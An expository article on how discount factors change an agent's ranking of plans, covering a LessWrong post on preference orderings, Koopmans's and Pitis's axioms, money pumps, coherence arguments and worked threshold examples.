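# Discounting over future states: how time preference changes the ranking of plans and arguments about preference cycles

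## States, moves and discount factors

In decision theory, discounting means giving a state less weight the further in the future it is. An agent choosing between plans needs some rule of this kind, because each plan leads through many states and the better ones do not always come first. Economists discount to compare profits from different years. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers build discounting into the quantity that the agents maximise.

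In *a confusion about preference orderings*, a post of 11 May on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) imagines an agent in state A that prefers C to A and A to B. The agent can't move directly from A to C, but it can stay in A, or go to B and from there to C. According to nostalgebraist, it should obviously go to B, even though it prefers A to B. A footnote adds the assumption that if the agent cares more about the state one step away than about the state two steps away, the difference is too small to change this answer.

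The post does not specify how weak the discounting must be. Its diagram cannot settle this because the arrows give only an ordinal ranking, which shows which states are better but not by how much. The diagram would be the same for an agent that finds B slightly dull and one that finds B agonising. Answering the question requires a number for the value of each state and a number for the discounting.

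### The parts of the problem

A state describes the world at one step and includes everything the agent cares about at that step. This is a strong condition, and nostalgebraist relies on it heavily. If the agent cares about how it reached C, or how much money it has, then "C" is an incomplete description and the diagram needs more states, such as "C after passing through B" or "C with $8".

A move takes the agent from one state to the next in one step, and staying put counts as a move. A plan is a sequence of moves fixed in advance, together with the states it produces. The example assumes that the agent can remain in C once it gets there, and compares two plans. Staying produces A, A, A and so on, while the detour produces B, C, C and so on.

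A policy is more general than a plan. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore's 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, so it specifies a move for every state. "From A go to B, from B go to C, in C stay" is a policy. An agent that starts in A and follows it carries out the detour, but the policy also covers an agent that starts in B.

The reward is the number that the agent receives at each step. In the general theory it can depend on the move as well as on the state. In the simple case, the reward for a step is just the utility of the state in which the agent arrives, where state utilities are numbers whose differences measure how strongly the agent prefers one state to another. Let B have utility 0, A utility 1 and C utility 2. (The numbers are only for illustration; nostalgebraist gives none.)

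The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1. For a plan that leads through the states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, with u for the utility of a state, the discounted sum is

u(s₁) + γ·u(s₂) + γ²·u(s₃) + …

The next state has weight 1, the one after it has weight γ, and the state t steps away has weight γ to the power t−1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same weights for rewards and describes an agent with γ near 0 as short-sighted. Economists often start counting one step earlier. In *Dynamic Programming*, Sargent and Stachurski (2024) give weight 1 to the current period's reward and start discounting with the next period's. When rewards depend only on states, this difference doesn't change the ranking of plans for any γ above 0, because the current state is the same under every plan and the rest is the sum above multiplied by γ.

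With γ = 0.9, staying in A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 and the detour is worth 0 + 0.9·2 + 0.81·2 + … = 18, so the agent should go to B. With γ = 0.2, staying is worth 1.25 and the detour 0.5, so it should stay. The agent has the same preferences between the three states and the same available moves in both cases. The ranking reverses at a threshold discount factor between 0.2 and 0.9, and this threshold depends on the gaps between the utilities.

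Kaelbling and colleagues make the same point with a larger example, in which an agent first chooses among three actions. At γ = 0.9 the actions are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second is best, narrowly ahead of the third. At γ = 0.2 the first is best. The third action leads to the highest average reward in the long run, but it is not the best choice at either discount factor.

### What the agent prefers, what it can reach and what it does

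The value of a state under a given policy is the discounted sum of the rewards the agent can expect from that state onward. For example, under the detour policy with γ = 0.9, an agent in C collects 2 at every step, so C has a value of 20. B also has a value of 20, because the agent is in C at every step after B. A has a value of 18.

So B has a higher value than A, even though it is the worst of the three states. In A, the agent chooses between moves by adding the reward of each move to the discounted value of the state it leads to. Going to B is worth 0 + 0.9·20 = 18. Staying in A for one step first is worth 1 + 0.9·18 = 17.2, so the agent gains nothing by delaying.

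Now suppose somebody locks the way from B to C, leaving open only the way back to A. B still has utility 0 and A still has utility 1, but the value of B falls from 20 to 10 because the agent's best option from B is to return to A and stay there. An agent in A no longer has any reason to leave, so its behaviour changes even though its preferences between states stay the same.

Nostalgebraist's main complaint is that discussions of rational preference often confuse preferences between states with choices of moves. People draw an arrow from A to C to show that the agent prefers C, then infer that the agent will only move along arrows. The inference holds for a greedy agent, one that improves its state at every step. It fails for any agent that plans, since going to B on the way to C means moving against an arrow.

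One could rescue the inference by drawing the arrows only after working out what the agent will do. The arrow between A and B would then flip, because B leads to C. nostalgebraist rejects this option, I think rightly. Under it, someone who thinks up a plan with several tedious steps would count as having suddenly come to prefer each step to whatever came before it. It is better to let the arrow describe a choice between two states when nothing follows either one, and to account for later states through planning. The formal theory already does this by defining the reward, the available moves, the value and the policy separately.

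A reply under the post, evidently by nostalgebraist, acknowledges that discounting would make the route from A through B to C less desirable than a direct jump. In the numbers above, the jump would be worth 20 and the detour is worth 18.

### How much weight the future gets

A discount factor γ is easier to interpret when converted to an interest rate. If money grows at a rate r per step, a dollar received one step later is worth 1/(1+r) dollars now. Setting this equal to γ gives r = (1−γ)/γ. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) lists this interpretation among the meanings of γ.

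The discount factor γ can also be converted to a number of steps. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), so the endless future has the same total weight as 1/(1−γ) steps at full weight. *POMRL* (2022) calls this number the "effective planning horizon".

| γ | Interest rate per step | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Share of weight within that horizon | Steps that hold 95% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
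| 0.5 | 100% | 2 steps | 75% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 steps | 65% | 29 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 100 steps | 63% | 299 |

States beyond the agent's horizon can still affect its choices, although the word "horizon" suggests otherwise. At γ = 0.9, about 35% of the weight falls on states more than ten steps away, and a large enough prize there can still decide the choice. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more strictly as the number of steps that holds all but a chosen small share of the weight. The last column of the table uses this definition with a share of 5%, which makes the horizon nearly three times as long for the two larger discount factors.

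Discounted sums also grow with γ because the total weight grows. Dividing each sum by the total weight, as *General Discounting versus Average Reward* does in its definition of discounted value, makes the sums comparable across discount factors. At γ = 0.9 the total weight is 10, so sums of 10 and 18 become 1 and 1.8, which are weighted averages on the same scale as the utilities. This division doesn't change the ranking of the plans at any one γ.

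These figures mean little unless one knows how long a step lasts. A discount factor of 0.99 per year is mild, but 0.99 per day gives a state one year away less than 3% of the weight of tomorrow's. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of an industrial process with hourly steps and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps. If γ is the chance of surviving each hour, it must be about 0.999998. That looks like almost perfect patience, but it corresponds to an effective horizon of about 56 years.

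### Impatience and survival

The engineering example relies on one of the two main readings of γ. On the other reading, γ measures impatience, meaning that the agent cares less about what comes later. Sargent and Stachurski use this reading for an unemployed worker who receives a wage offer each period and can take it or wait for a better one. The lower the worker's discount factor, the more tempting it is to accept a reasonable offer now. The footnote in nostalgebraist's post also describes discounting in terms of how much the agent cares about nearer and further states.

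On the survival reading, the agent cares equally about every state it will reach, but after each step the process continues with probability γ and ends with probability 1−γ. The first step is certain, so the state t steps away occurs with probability γ^(t−1), which is also its weight in the discounted sum. The expected total of undiscounted rewards over a lifetime of random length therefore equals the discounted total over an endless one. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) gives the example of a discount factor of 0.95, which corresponds to a mean lifetime of 19 periods. The formula 1/(1−γ) gives 20 because it also counts the starting period.

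The arithmetic of the detour is the same on both readings, but the explanation differs. At γ = 0.2, an impatient agent stays in A because it hardly cares about C. A perfectly patient agent also stays, because it has an 80% chance of never getting past B. For the second agent, "how weak is weak enough?" is an empirical question, which evidence on how often such processes break off would help answer.

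Dewanto and Gallagher point out that interpreting a single γ as the chance of survival requires the chance of stopping to be the same in every state, whatever the agent does. That is false if B is a narrow ledge and A is a sofa. The danger of B then belongs in the description of the moves rather than in the discount factor.

A third use of γ is mathematical convenience. Without discounting, the rewards from staying in A for ever and from staying in C for ever both add up to infinity, so the sums can't rank the two plans. Any γ below 1 keeps the sums finite as long as the rewards are bounded. Dewanto and Gallagher call a discount factor artificial when it is introduced for reasons like this and comes from neither the agent's tastes nor the environment. An artificial γ can still change which plan ranks highest, even though that change doesn't reflect anything the agent wants.

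### Cycles of preference and cycles of movement

So far the agent has had an orderly ranking, but some agents may not. An agent has a preference cycle if, for instance, it prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. This is different from a cycle of movement, which is a route that returns to the state where it began.

Circular movement and cyclic preferences can each occur without the other. If we change the orderly agent's example so that C has utility 5 but the agent must return to A after one step there, then at γ = 0.9 circling through A, B and C forever is worth about 19.6, against 10 for staying in A. The agent therefore circles forever, even though its preferences contain no cycle. One commenter under nostalgebraist's post describes a traveller who wants to fly from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back to Chicago without end, which may be silly and wasteful but involves no contradiction.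 Conversely, an agent with a preference cycle may never move, if no moves are open to it.

No state utilities can represent a preference cycle. B would need a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C, which would make A's number higher than itself. Without state utilities, the discounted sum can't be calculated. In another footnote, nostalgebraist suggests that this, if anything, may be the real objection to such preferences.

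As defined above, a state includes everything the agent cares about, so going round a loop does no harm in itself. An agent that is back in A after ten thousand rounds has lost nothing. For the agent to be harmed, something it cares about has to decrease along the way, and the states have to include how much of it is left.

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each by enough to pay $1 for the switch. If it starts in A with $10, it pays to move to B, then to C, then back to A, where it has $7. It accepted each trade because of its own preferences, but since it also prefers more money to less, it likes its final position less than its starting one. It can't recover the $3, so a trader can take it through the cycle again and leave it with $4. The usual conclusion is that cyclic preferences are irrational. But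 the argument assumes that the agent judges each trade separately, looking only one step ahead, and nostalgebraist objects that such an agent would also never go through a less preferred state to reach a more preferred one, even if its preferences had no cycle.

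## From preferences between states to preferences between sequences

An agent that looks more than one step ahead has to compare sequences of states, and a ranking of the states settles only some of these comparisons. With the three states used so far, where C is better than A and A is better than B, there are nine two-step sequences, which make 36 pairs. If a sequence counts as better whenever it is at least as good at both steps and better at one of them, the ranking of states settles 27 of the pairs. In each of the other nine, one sequence is better at the first step and the other is better at the second. For example, staying in A for two steps is better at the first step than going to B and then C, but worse at the second.

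To choose between the sequences (A, A) and (B, C), the agent needs strengths of preference, such as the earlier utilities of 0 for B, 1 for A and 2 for C. It also needs a rule for combining the steps. If it adds the utilities, the sequences tie at 2. It prefers (A, A) if it judges a sequence by its worst state, and (B, C) if it judges by the last state. An agent that adds utilities must also decide how much weight to give each step. Discounting the second step by any γ below 1 breaks the tie in favour of (A, A), because 1 + γ is then more than 2γ.

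A discounted sum fills all these gaps, but it is only one way to fill them, and an agent can have sensible preferences that no discounted sum reproduces.

### The conditions behind a discounted sum

The economist Tjalling Koopmans worked out what kind of preferences lead to discounting. His *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960) shows that a few simple postulates about the utility of endless consumption programmes imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. *Time discounting under uncertainty* (Bastianello and Faro, 2020) gives a tidier version for an agent with a complete and transitive ranking of endless sequences. A discounted sum with a continuous utility function and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 represents the ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. The discount factor is unique, and so is the utility function, apart from the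 choice of zero and unit.

Because of this uniqueness, an ordinal ranking of sequences determines numerical values that a ranking of states does not. Suppose an agent is indifferent between C for one step followed by B forever, and B for one step followed by C forever. Its γ must be 0.5, the only value at which the first step weighs as much as all later steps together. If the agent is also indifferent between A forever and B for one step followed by C forever, the utility of A must be halfway between those of B and C.

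Time separability makes a sum possible. If two sequences differ only in their first two steps, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what comes afterwards. A taste for variety violates this condition. For example, a diner might like pizza and curry equally but hate eating the same thing two nights in a row. If Wednesday's dinner is pizza, she wants pizza on Monday and curry on Tuesday. If Wednesday's dinner is curry, she wants the reverse. No choice of γ and utilities for pizza and curry reproduces both preferences. We can still use a sum if we treat "curry after pizza" and "curry after curry" as different states, but this makes the list of states longer.

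HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* describes a weaker version of separability, which requires the first step and the rest of the sequence to be independent of each other. The diner violates this version too, but it allows rules other than sums. Under these rules, which economists call recursive, the value of a sequence can be any suitable function of the utility of the first state and the value of the remainder. Becker and Boyd, who survey recursive rules, attribute the dominance of additive utility in economic dynamics to its mathematical simplicity and remark that economists disregarded its plausibility.

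The stationarity condition keeps γ the same from step to step. It requires an agent that prefers one sequence to another to keep that preference when both are delayed by one step and the same state is added at the start of each. Bastianello and Faro give the example of a doctoral candidate who is indifferent between two universities. One pays her 10, 20 and 1 in the first three months, and the other pays 5, 23 and 2. A new law then delays the academic year by a month and requires every university to pay 7 for that month. Under stationarity, the candidate stays indifferent.

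But suppose she likes her pay to rise. The first offer now starts with a rise from 7 to 10, and the second with a cut from 7 to 5. She has a good reason to prefer the first, but stationarity rules out that preference. It also rules out caring about particular dates, such as wanting to be in C on one's fiftieth birthday, because an extra step at the start moves C to the wrong day. Agents whose discount rate changes with distance in time also violate stationarity.

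Stationarity is more demanding under uncertainty. Bastianello and Faro describe a manager choosing between solar and carbon technology before an election. Solar pays 10 if the Democrats win and carbon pays 10 if the Republicans win. She thinks both results are equally likely, so she is indifferent. Then both subsidies are delayed by a year, and the Republicans promise a tax cut worth 7 in the first year if they win. The tax cut is the same for both investments, so stationarity requires her to remain indifferent. But carbon now gives her both payments if the Republicans win and nothing if the Democrats win, while solar gives her one payment whoever wins.

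A prudent manager would prefer solar. A discounted sum of expected utilities can't represent her reason, because it uses each year's odds separately and ignores whether good outcomes in different years occur together. Bastianello and Faro therefore also study a weaker stationarity condition, which applies only when the inserted payment offers no such hedge. This condition leads to a more general formula that still has a single discount factor but replaces probabilities with weights that need not add up as probabilities do.

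Monotonicity looks harder to reject, but some plausible preferences violate it. It requires that a sequence at least as good as another at every step be at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better at some step. Someone who wants to have earned her success may prefer a poor first year followed by comfort to comfort throughout. In the notation of the detour, she ranks B, C, C, … above C, C, C, …, although the second sequence is no worse at any step.

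The other two conditions, sensitivity and continuity, concern the far future. Sensitivity requires that a change in the first step alone can sometimes matter, which excludes agents that care only about the long run. Continuity requires, roughly, that sequences which agree for long enough from the start have nearly the same rank. As n grows, n steps in B followed by C for ever becomes closer to B for ever, which is worse than A for ever, so beyond some n the agent must prefer staying in A. With utilities of 0 for B, 1 for A and 2 for C, and γ = 0.9, the agent accepts six steps in B but not seven. An agent that would accept any finite number of steps in B to reach C for ever violates continuity.

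Continuity forces γ to be below 1, even though none of the five conditions is about impatience. Replacing B with C at a single step t steps away adds γ^(t−1) times the difference in utility. As t grows, the two sequences become more alike, so this gain must shrink towards zero, and it does so only if γ is below 1. The theorem therefore excludes anyone who saves the best for last, preferring A and then C to C and then A when everything afterwards is the same.

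The result is that over an endless future, an agent cannot combine full patience with the rest of the list. This does not make patience irrational, since one could equally well give up continuity. Over a fixed, finite number of steps, a sum with equal weights is continuous, so the conflict does not arise. The conditions also allow both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.999, although agents with those two values would disagree about the detour.

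### Preferences over policies and Pitis's axioms

Koopmans's programmes are fixed in advance, whereas an agent in an uncertain world chooses policies. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asks what rational preferences look like in that setting. The agent ranks "prospects", each of which combines a starting state with a policy to follow from there. Pitis argues that ranking sequences alone is not enough, because a sequence contains what happened but not what could have happened. If a walker crosses a ledge safely, the record of her walk doesn't show what she would have done after a fall. It is unclear whether to judge her by the outcome or by the quality of her choices.

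Pitis assumes that preferences between prospects don't depend on the date or on the path so far, and adds seven axioms:

1. Asymmetry: if the agent prefers p to q, it does not also prefer q to p.
2. Negative transitivity: if it does not prefer p to q, and does not prefer q to r, then it does not prefer p to r.
3. Independence: if it prefers p to q, it also prefers a gamble between p and r to a gamble between q and r at the same odds.
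4. Continuity: if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is better than q and another is worse.
5. Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies are equally good in a state if they produce the same course of events from there, even if they differ in places that the agent will never reach.
6. Dynamic consistency: the agent ranks two ways of continuing in the same order just before a move and just after it, before the outcome of the move is known.
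7. Horizon continuity: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another one comes as close as one likes, for large n, to following the first policy for ever.

The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility theory. Asymmetry and negative transitivity together exclude preference cycles, so the theorem does not apply to an agent with cyclic preferences. The independence axiom is about gambles and is different from separability between dates, which is not on the list. Pitis assumes nothing in place of separability, and the resulting formula is more general than a discounted sum.

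For a move a in state s, followed by a policy Π, Pitis derives

U(s, a, then Π) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

where s′ is the next state and E stands for the expected value. The proof is short. Fix the state and the move. Before the move, the agent has a utility function over ways of continuing, and after the move it has another. By dynamic consistency the two represent the same preferences, and by the expected utility theorem two such functions can differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant. The constant is the reward R and the multiple is Γ, which does the work of a discount factor. Nothing in the argument makes the multiple the same for every state and move.

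Pitis shows the difference this makes with a walker on a cliff that has three parallel paths. The walker can drop down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Walking forever on the low path has utility 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. Pitis also gives utilities for several mixed routes. A model with one state per path, one reward per move and a fixed γ can match the utilities of the mixed routes, but then it gets those of two of the endless walks wrong.

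| Route | Utility in the example | Value with fixed γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle, drop to the low path at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, stay one step, then drop | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, drop twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, stay one step, then drop twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

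The fixed-γ model ranks the middle path above the high path for every value of γ, the reverse of the walker's preference. Delaying the drop by one step lowers the value of either path by 10 (from 80 to 70 on the middle path, from 70 to 60 on the high one). With a fixed γ, each further step of delay lowers the value by γ times as much as the step before, so delaying forever lowers it by 10/(1−γ) in total on both paths. The middle path starts 10 ahead, so it also finishes 10 ahead.

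The more general formula reproduces all the utilities. In Pitis's version, a step along the high path has a reward of 25 and a multiple of 0.5, a step along the middle path has a reward of 0 and a multiple of 0.875, and all other moves have a multiple of 0.9. Delay on the high path now lowers utility by 10, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. These reductions add up to 20, which leaves 70 − 20 = 50. On the middle path the reductions shrink more slowly and add up to 80, which leaves 0.

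Separability fails here, as it does in the case of the diner. A step on the high path has a high value itself but halves the value of everything after it, so it is the better of the two steps only when the rest of the walk is worth less than about 67.

These preferences look less odd if discounting is read as the chance of survival. Suppose γ is 0.9 everywhere, but the walk may also end early in a fourth state worth nothing. If a walker who stays on the high path has a 5/9 chance of being able to continue, the effective multiple is 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5. On the middle path, a 35/36 chance gives 0.875. A model with four states and a fixed γ can therefore match the numbers in the table, but only by adding this risk to the description of the cliff. Modeling an agent who has these preferences on a perfectly safe cliff still requires a variable multiple.

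Multiples above 1, which the axioms also allow, cannot be survival probabilities. Pitis changes the example so that a walker who tries to stay on the high path trips half of the time and slides to the middle, and sets the multiple for trying to stay at 1.2. Suppose the walker plans to keep trying to stay on the high path and, after a slide, to drop to the low path as soon as possible. The utility X of this plan satisfies X = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5·X + 0.5 × 80), so X is 182.5. The rewards along an unbroken walk on the high path would add up to infinity, but such a walk has probability zero. Horizon continuity requires the effect of later steps on utility to shrink toward zero, and it does, because each further step on the high path is only half as likely as the last.

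Earlier economists derived the same kind of formula but capped the multiple at 1, because they assumed that every conceivable sequence has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. If a move had a multiple above 1, repeatedly adding it to the front of a sequence could push the utility past any bound. Pitis replies that an agent need not have preferences about sequences that cannot occur, such as a chess game in which White plays the same opening move forever.

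How seriously the cliff example undermines ordinary discounting depends on what the model is for. Pitis also proves that for any γ below 1, exactly one set of rewards gives the correct best policy and the correct value for it. In the table of routes, the middle column and the fixed-γ column agree on every route that matters for finding the best one. The errors are among inferior plans, and they matter to an agent that can't find or carry out the best plan.

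Another drawback is that one has to calculate these rewards from the utilities of the plans, and they change with γ. At γ = 0.9, the reward for staying on the high path is −3, although walking there forever has a utility of 50, so the reward no longer measures how much the agent likes the state. An agent that starts with state utilities and has to work out what to do, as in the detour, could not refit the rewards without already having the ranking of plans it is trying to find.

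### Long-run averages and final states

Some rules for ranking sequences use no discount factor. One ranks them by their long-run average, which is the value that the average utility of the first n steps approaches as n grows. Another ranks them by their state at one fixed date. Here are both rules beside two discounted averages, with the same utilities of 0, 1 and 2.

| Rule | A for ever | B once, then C for ever | C ten times, then A for ever |
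|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted average, γ = 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.00 |
| Discounted average, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.65 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| State at step 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The long-run average favours the detour however bad B is, because a single step has no effect on the limit. This agrees with nostalgebraist's verdict and needs no assumption about weak discounting. But by the same reasoning, even a million steps in C are worth nothing to an agent that ends up in A. The rule violates sensitivity and continuity. It also violates Pitis's horizon continuity, because staying in C for n steps and then leaving for A averages 1 for every n, while staying in C for ever averages 2. Policies that are best for every γ close to 1 don't pass up good early steps in this way.

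Judging by the final state is natural for a chess player, who cares about the result and not about how the board looked on the way. An agent that judges sequences this way will accept any series of bad states that ends well, because it puts all the weight on the last step. Setting γ = 0 instead puts all the weight on the next step.

This rule is permissive, but it still excludes some behaviour. A result that circulates on LessWrong as a toy coherence theorem identifies the policies that make no sense for such an agent. It assumes a world without chance, in which the agent always knows its state and has a fixed number of steps. Suppose that X and Y can both be reached from two different states at the same step, and the policy goes to X from one and to Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, the final state it reaches from X must be at least as good as the one it reaches from Y, and vice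 versa, so the two final states are equally good.

A policy can contain several inconsistencies like this, and the equalities they imply may link all the final states in a chain. The policy is then optimal only for an agent that is indifferent between all final states. The theorem also includes the converse, that any policy without such a chain is optimal for some agent that prefers some final states to others.

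Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other or stay put, and its policy goes from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. On the last step, it chooses B over the other two states when it starts in A, C when it starts in B, and A when it starts in C, so all three must be equally good. The proof involves no money or trader. With the same moves, an agent that maximises a discounted sum of fixed state utilities can also follow this cycle only if the three states are equally good, whatever the value of γ, because its best plan is to go to the best state and stay there.

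The theorem depends on the agent caring only about the last step. If the rewards for earlier steps can be anything, every policy is optimal for some rewards, because one can attach a large enough reward to each move the policy makes. A defender of the theorem can accept this, but then the theorem constrains the agent only over stretches where it gets no reward and is working towards something later.

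The argument also depends on different routes leading to the same state. Suppose a house has a front door and a side door, both of which lead to rooms X and Y. A visitor who cares only about the room, and isn't indifferent between the two, has no reason to choose X from the front and Y from the side. But if "X by the front door" and "X by the side door" are different states, those choices are optimal for a visitor who likes to walk straight ahead.

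### Preferences over whole histories

The most general option is to let the agent rank complete histories, from the first state to the last, in any order it likes. This allows for the diner who wants variety, the candidate who wants rising pay and the person who wants to have earned her success, as well as for goals that no ranking of momentary states can express. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo gives the example of wanting to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. In any one year the world may contain no reliable trace of who read the book in earlier years, so no single state determines whether the author succeeded. Similarly, a musician who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied to play the last note with a false memory of having played the rest.

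The drawback is that preferences between histories are compatible with almost any behaviour. Ngo considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley and a third $50 to return to San Francisco. If the traveller has preferences only between cities and money, this looks like a mistake. If she has preferences between histories, she may rank the ones with round trips highest. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that, whatever an agent has done, some utility function rates that history above all others. Both works credit Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, with the argument.

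Shah's argument was a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had claimed that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us because optimisation removes behaviour that wastes resources. A common answer to Shah is that evolution and training reward results, and so would remove a preference for paying to travel in circles. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how agents arise and what they end up caring about, and it doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

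Ngo argues that going back to preferences over states doesn't restore a purely formal test, because nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes home sunburnt, a little older and with new memories. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later seems inconsistent, but strictly speaking the second offer is different, since she now remembers refusing the first. We call her inconsistent because we treat that difference as trivial, but the axioms don't require her to. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour. This conclusion doesn't directly cover discounting because, to avoid complications, his definition of coherence over states assumes an endless future with no discounting. In a later note he doubts that his two definitions are useful, though he stands by the broad argument.

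The dispute came up again in the comments on nostalgebraist's post, where one commenter held that the objects of preference should, strictly speaking, be complete histories of the world, and that anything coarser is a convenient approximation. nostalgebraist objected that nobody ever chooses between complete histories, and that people compare possible lives by thinking about the events in them, so the preferences they use are about those events. He added that a theory of preferences over complete histories has almost no content, since an agent could want something entirely different at every moment without violating it.

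The commenter answered that agents are indifferent to most details, so we can group histories into large classes, such as all those in which the agent wears a red shirt next Monday. Someone who likes red shirts on weekdays and green ones at weekends, and pays a dollar to switch each time, is then consistent. But someone with a preference cycle about next Monday's shirt can still be led to pay for a series of trades that returns her to the shirt she started with, provided she doesn't care about the trades themselves.

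I find this answer convincing as a defence of preferences over histories, but accepting it means granting most of what nostalgebraist wanted. A theory of histories excludes behaviour only when it specifies which differences between histories the agent ignores, and an agent that ignores how it reached C again has preferences about states. Pitis makes this precise by treating two histories as the same internal state if they end in the same world state and the agent would rank all possible continuations the same way after both. These internal states are defined by the agent's preferences, and there may be infinitely many of them even when the world has only a few states.

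A discounted sum assumes much more than a theory of whole histories does. With three states and ten steps, there are 59,049 possible histories, and a theory of whole histories allows any ranking of them. If B is the worst state and C the best, a discounted sum ranks them all using only two numbers, the position of A's value between those of B and C and the discount factor γ.

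## When a worse first step is worth taking

An agent that stays in A forever collects u(A) at every step, which adds up to u(A)/(1−γ). An agent that goes through B and then remains in C collects u(B) once and u(C) from the second step on, which adds up to u(B) + γ·u(C)/(1−γ). Multiplying both sums by 1−γ turns them into weighted averages, and the detour wins when

(1−γ)·u(B) + γ·u(C) > u(A)

The first step holds a share 1−γ of the total weight, and all the later steps together hold the share γ. Solving for γ gives

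γ > (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(C) − u(B))

The right-hand side is the threshold discount factor, which is A's position on a scale from 0 at B to 1 at C. With the earlier utilities of 0 for B, 1 for A and 2 for C, the threshold is 0.5, so the agent stayed at A when γ = 0.2 and left when γ = 0.9.

From here on, let A have utility 6, B 0 and C 10, so the threshold is 0.6. All the numbers in this section are illustrative. Adding 100 to all three utilities, or doubling them, doesn't change the threshold.

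The agent could also wait in A for n steps before leaving. The average for that plan gives weight 1−γⁿ to the average for staying and γⁿ to the average for the detour, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. Staying longer in B or leaving C only lowers the sum. It is therefore enough to compare the two original plans.

Counting only the differences between the detour and A gives the same threshold. The detour brings 6 less than A at the first step and 4 more at each later step. The discounted gains sum to 4γ/(1−γ), which exceeds 6 when γ is above 0.6. In general, the threshold is the loss at the first step divided by the sum of that loss and the gain per later step.

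*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives the same condition for an agent that gives something up in order to learn. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.6 on every pull. A second machine has a 20% chance of being one that pays 1 on every pull and otherwise never pays, and a single pull reveals which. Trying the second machine lowers the expected payoff of that pull by 0.4. In return, the agent has a 20% chance of gaining 0.4 on every later pull, an average gain of 0.08 per pull. Trying the second machine is worthwhile if γ exceeds 0.4/0.48, or about 0.83.

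### Longer detours and shorter rewards

If the agent has to spend k steps in B before it reaches C, the steps in C carry a share γᵏ of the weight, so γᵏ must exceed 0.6. This means γ must be above about 0.903 for k = 5 and above about 0.950 for k = 10. An agent with γ = 0.9 will accept at most four steps in B, one with γ = 0.99 at most 50, and one with γ = 0.999 at most 510. When γ is close to 1, this maximum is about half the effective horizon of 1/(1−γ) steps.

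The original example also lets the agent stay in C forever. Suppose instead that it must return to A after one step in C. It then gives up 6 and gets back 4 a step later, which is a loss of 2 even without discounting, so no γ can justify the trip. If C lasts two steps, the gains are 4γ + 4γ², which exceed 6 when γ is above about 0.823. A commenter under *a confusion about preference orderings* complained that the diagrams leave out how long the agent spends in worse states and how long the preferred state lasts. The complaint is fair, since nostalgebraist's conclusion that the agent should obviously go to B depends on C lasting.

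The table gives the threshold for several combinations. In each case the agent returns to A for good when C ends.

| Steps in B | C lasts 2 steps | C lasts 10 steps | C lasts 20 steps | C lasts forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 5 | no γ suffices | 0.962 | 0.916 | 0.903 |
| 10 | no γ suffices | no γ suffices | 0.981 | 0.950 |

The agent loses 6 on each step in B and gains 4 on each step in C, so it needs more than one and a half steps in C for every step in B to make a net gain. Once C lasts well beyond that minimum, extending it further hardly lowers the γ needed to justify a short detour. A one-step detour needs almost the same γ whether it leads to ten steps in C or to C forever.

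The agent's stay in C may also end at an unpredictable time. If the agent has a 50% chance of being sent back to A after each step in C, it stays for two steps on average, but the threshold is 0.857 instead of 0.823. The threshold is higher because part of that average comes from occasional long stays, whose later steps are discounted more.

Time in B sometimes makes C better, as when B is training. Suppose the utility of C equals the number of steps the agent has spent in B. Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule is to wait as long as the reward's percentage growth rate is higher than the discount rate. Here the reward grows by a fixed amount per step, so after k steps it is growing by about 1/k of its current value per step. At a discount rate of 5% per step (γ of about 0.951), the agent should therefore leave B after 20 steps. The plan is worth an average of about 7.4 per step, which is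 more than the 6 from staying in A. At γ = 0.9, the best time to leave is after nine or ten steps, but the plan is worth only 3.5, so the agent should stay in A.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, simulated a detour of this kind. At every step, their agent could take a reward of 4 and return to the start, or take nothing and move along a chain whose sixth move gave a reward of 1,000. The larger reward lasted only one step but was enough to make up for the rewards given up along the way. The agent knew its environment but chose its moves by sampling possible futures up to ten steps ahead, which gives only approximate answers.

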